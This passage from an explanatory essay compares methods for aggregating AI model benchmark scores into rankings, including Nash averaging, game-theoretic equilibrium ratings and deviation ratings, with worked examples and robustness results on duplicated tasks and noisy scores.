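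In the table, B's average score is 66 and A's is 65, whether or not C and D take part. Suppose benchmark 3 is a translation test, and the organizer switches to a stricter measure that halves everyone's score on it. A now averages 58.3 and B 57.7, so A wins. Both measures put the models in the same order on benchmark 3, but the stricter one halves B's lead there. The organizer could divide the scores on each benchmark by their standard deviation, as CASP does, but the weights would then depend again on which models take part.

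The choice of tasks also sets the weights. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example in which three models attempt three tasks, and then the organizer adds a fourth that is nearly a copy of the third:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
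| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

The near-copy reverses the whole ranking. An organizer who spotted it could drop it, but duplicates are not always obvious. HELM Lite used one set of Google search questions twice, once with a relevant passage and once without. A Google model did best with the passage and a Meta model did best without it, which suggests that using the questions twice was not simply double counting.

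### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed Nash averaging, which sets the task weights automatically. They imagine a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks a task. The first player receives the model's score on that task and the second loses the same amount, so the second looks for tasks on which the models do badly. Both players can choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their own probabilities while the other's stay the same. The task player's equilibrium probabilities become the weights, and each model's rating is its weighted average score.

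The example with three tasks is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the task player picks task 1 with probability w and task 3 otherwise. The models' average scores are then:

- A: 76 + 13w
- B: 85
- C: 99 − 20w

The task player wants the highest of these scores to be as low as possible. Raising w raises A's score and lowers C's, so the task player should pick the point where the two are equal, at w = 23/33, or about 0.70. A and C both average 85.06 there, and B averages 85.

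To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose the model player picks A with probability 20/33 and C otherwise. The model player's expected score is then 85.06 on tasks 1 and 3 and 85.52 on task 2, so the task player has no reason to use task 2. The model player also has no reason to switch to B.

The near-copy of task 3 would give the model player 85.27, so the task player ignores that too. All three ratings stay exactly the same when the organizer adds it. If the fourth task were a perfect copy, the two copies would share task 3's weight. (Where there are several equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.)

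Nash averaging also works for models that play against each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three then have an Elo rating of 0 (Elo uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry). Adding a second copy of C lowers A's Elo rating to −63 and raises B's to 63. Under Nash averaging, all the ratings stay at 0.

#### The hardest task can decide everything

The first table in this section shows a serious weakness of Nash averaging. B's worst score is 50, on benchmark 3, and no other model does better there. The task player therefore always picks benchmark 3, and the model player always picks B. The other two benchmarks get no weight, so A finishes last of the four despite having the best score on both.

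Rescaling each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 would help, and A and B would then tie at 0.86. Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled scores in much the same way when they tested the method on 20 entrants in 54 Atari video games. But rescaling lets the worst model help set the scale, which gives weak models some influence again.

In the Atari test, human players tied for first with the best AI systems. Balduzzi and colleagues took this to suggest that AI had not yet surpassed human performance on the games. Such a tie is weak evidence about overall ability, because an entrant can reach it by doing well on the few games that receive weight. DeepMind announced in 2020 that a later system, Agent57, had outperformed the human benchmark.

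Small changes in results can also cause large changes in ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three players in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C only just beats A. All three have a rating of 0. If A improves slightly and now only just beats C, A beats both of the others and takes all the weight. B's rating drops to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of beating A, although B's results have hardly changed.

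### Adding a third player

Two later methods from DeepMind use a three-player game. Two players each pick a model, and the third picks the prompt or task on which the models compete. The third player scores higher when the two models' results are further apart, so it has no reason to choose a prompt or task that every model fails.

Such games usually have many equilibria, which can give different ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on 500 prompts and found 80 equilibria in which no player chooses at random. Depending on which of these an organizer picked, the top model could be Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers also calculated 128 approximate equilibria with random choices, each with a different set of ratings.

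To solve this, they begin with players who choose almost at random, then gradually make them more responsive to their payoffs and follow the path to an equilibrium. The starting probabilities matter because, if all options began equal, ten copies of a prompt would together have ten times the probability of one. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how similar the options are and treat copies as a single option.

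They argue that the resulting equilibrium is a natural choice because it is the least risky of the 128 for players who don't know which one the others have in mind. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it is hard to see why a company looking for a good model should care about it.

To test the ratings, they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo ranking had fallen a long way, but it still came first under the new ratings even with 500. Without added prompts, the new rankings were close to the Elo ones, with a few models moving by a place or two.

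The new ratings clearly withstood the copies, but the test doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro deserved first place, because it was also the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

They also simulated developers who train each new model to get the highest rating. The models specialized in whichever skill the prompts tested most under Elo, but improved across a wider range of skills under the new ratings.

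#### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose an equilibrium. Suppose an organizer draws two models and a task from a probability distribution and assigns one to each of the three players. For each model, we can calculate how much a player would gain on average by ignoring the draw and always using that model. If no player would gain on average by always using the same model or task, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

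Many distributions usually qualify. Marris and colleagues narrow them down in steps:

1. Find the distributions that make the most tempting switch as unattractive as possible.
2. Fix the gain from that switch.
3. Do the same for the remaining switches, until every gain is fixed.

A model's rating is the gain from switching to it, so it can't be higher than zero. Several distributions may remain at the end, but they all give the same ratings. Adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change any ratings, because switching to the copy gains as much as switching to the original.

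They tried this on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. Their strengths differed; Claude, for example, did well at generating code and Gemini at summarizing.

Marris and colleagues think the tie is a good result because no model was best at everything, and any ranking of the four would depend on how much someone values each task. I think this is right when the reader's needs are unknown. But most people who consult a leaderboard want to choose a model, and they would probably do better to average the scores on the tasks they care about.

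Deviation ratings are also hard to explain, and few readers could check whether one is plausible. A rating of −0.05 means that a player would lose 0.05 points by always using the model instead of following a certain probability distribution over pairs of models and tasks. By contrast, a mean win rate of 0.78 means that a model beat 78% of the others, on average across benchmarks.

### Near-copies and noisy scores

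The guarantees for all these methods cover only exact copies, and even two entries of the same model will usually get slightly different scores.

Liu and colleagues tested near-copies by adding random noise to the results of up to 1,000 duplicated prompts. The new rankings changed only gradually, while the Elo ranking degraded about as much as before. However, the noise was at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the results of two differently worded prompts that test the same skill could easily differ by far more.

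Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of Nash averaging and several other methods in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. They simulated 8 models and 50 tasks, each with its own ranking of the models, usually close to a known true ranking. Each method received noisy scores for two models at a time and updated its ranking after each comparison. The researchers then repeated the test with 8 near-copies added, each ranked just above or just below its original on every task.

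This table gives the share of pairs of original models in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 comparisons:

| Method | Without copies | With eight near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 11.6% |

Ranked pairs is a voting rule under which clones can't change who wins an ordinary election. Here it did worse than Elo, which has no such protection. Nash averaging did worst of all. Lanctot and colleagues explain that it gives the most weight to the tasks with the lowest scores, where the order of the models may be far from the true ranking.

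The comparison is a little unfair to Nash averaging, which doesn't try to find the typical order across tasks. A second version, which updates its weights gradually instead of solving the whole game again, had an error of only 1.0% with the near-copies. The researchers chose the models to copy at random, whereas a developer would copy whichever model helped most. The test shows that a guarantee against exact copies doesn't make a ranking accurate, but not that Elo is safe from deliberate manipulation.

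Simple averages did much worse on real results from eight entrants in 57 Atari games. Their error was 24% to 26%, depending on how many of the top places counted, while Elo's was 1% to 3%. These figures are, loosely, the share of pairs put in the wrong order. But Atari has no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues measured error against the order that disagreed least with the rankings on individual games. That favours methods that look only at who beat whom.

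They didn't test deviation ratings or Liu and colleagues' ratings, so there is less evidence on how noisy scores affect them. Both methods also need a result for every pair of models on every prompt. Arena doesn't have these results because each vote compares only two models, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench. Liu and colleagues had an AI judge compare each pair eight times on each prompt, which took about 544,000 judgments for 17 models. The same procedure would take about 179 million judgments for 300 models, roughly the size of Arena's main leaderboard.
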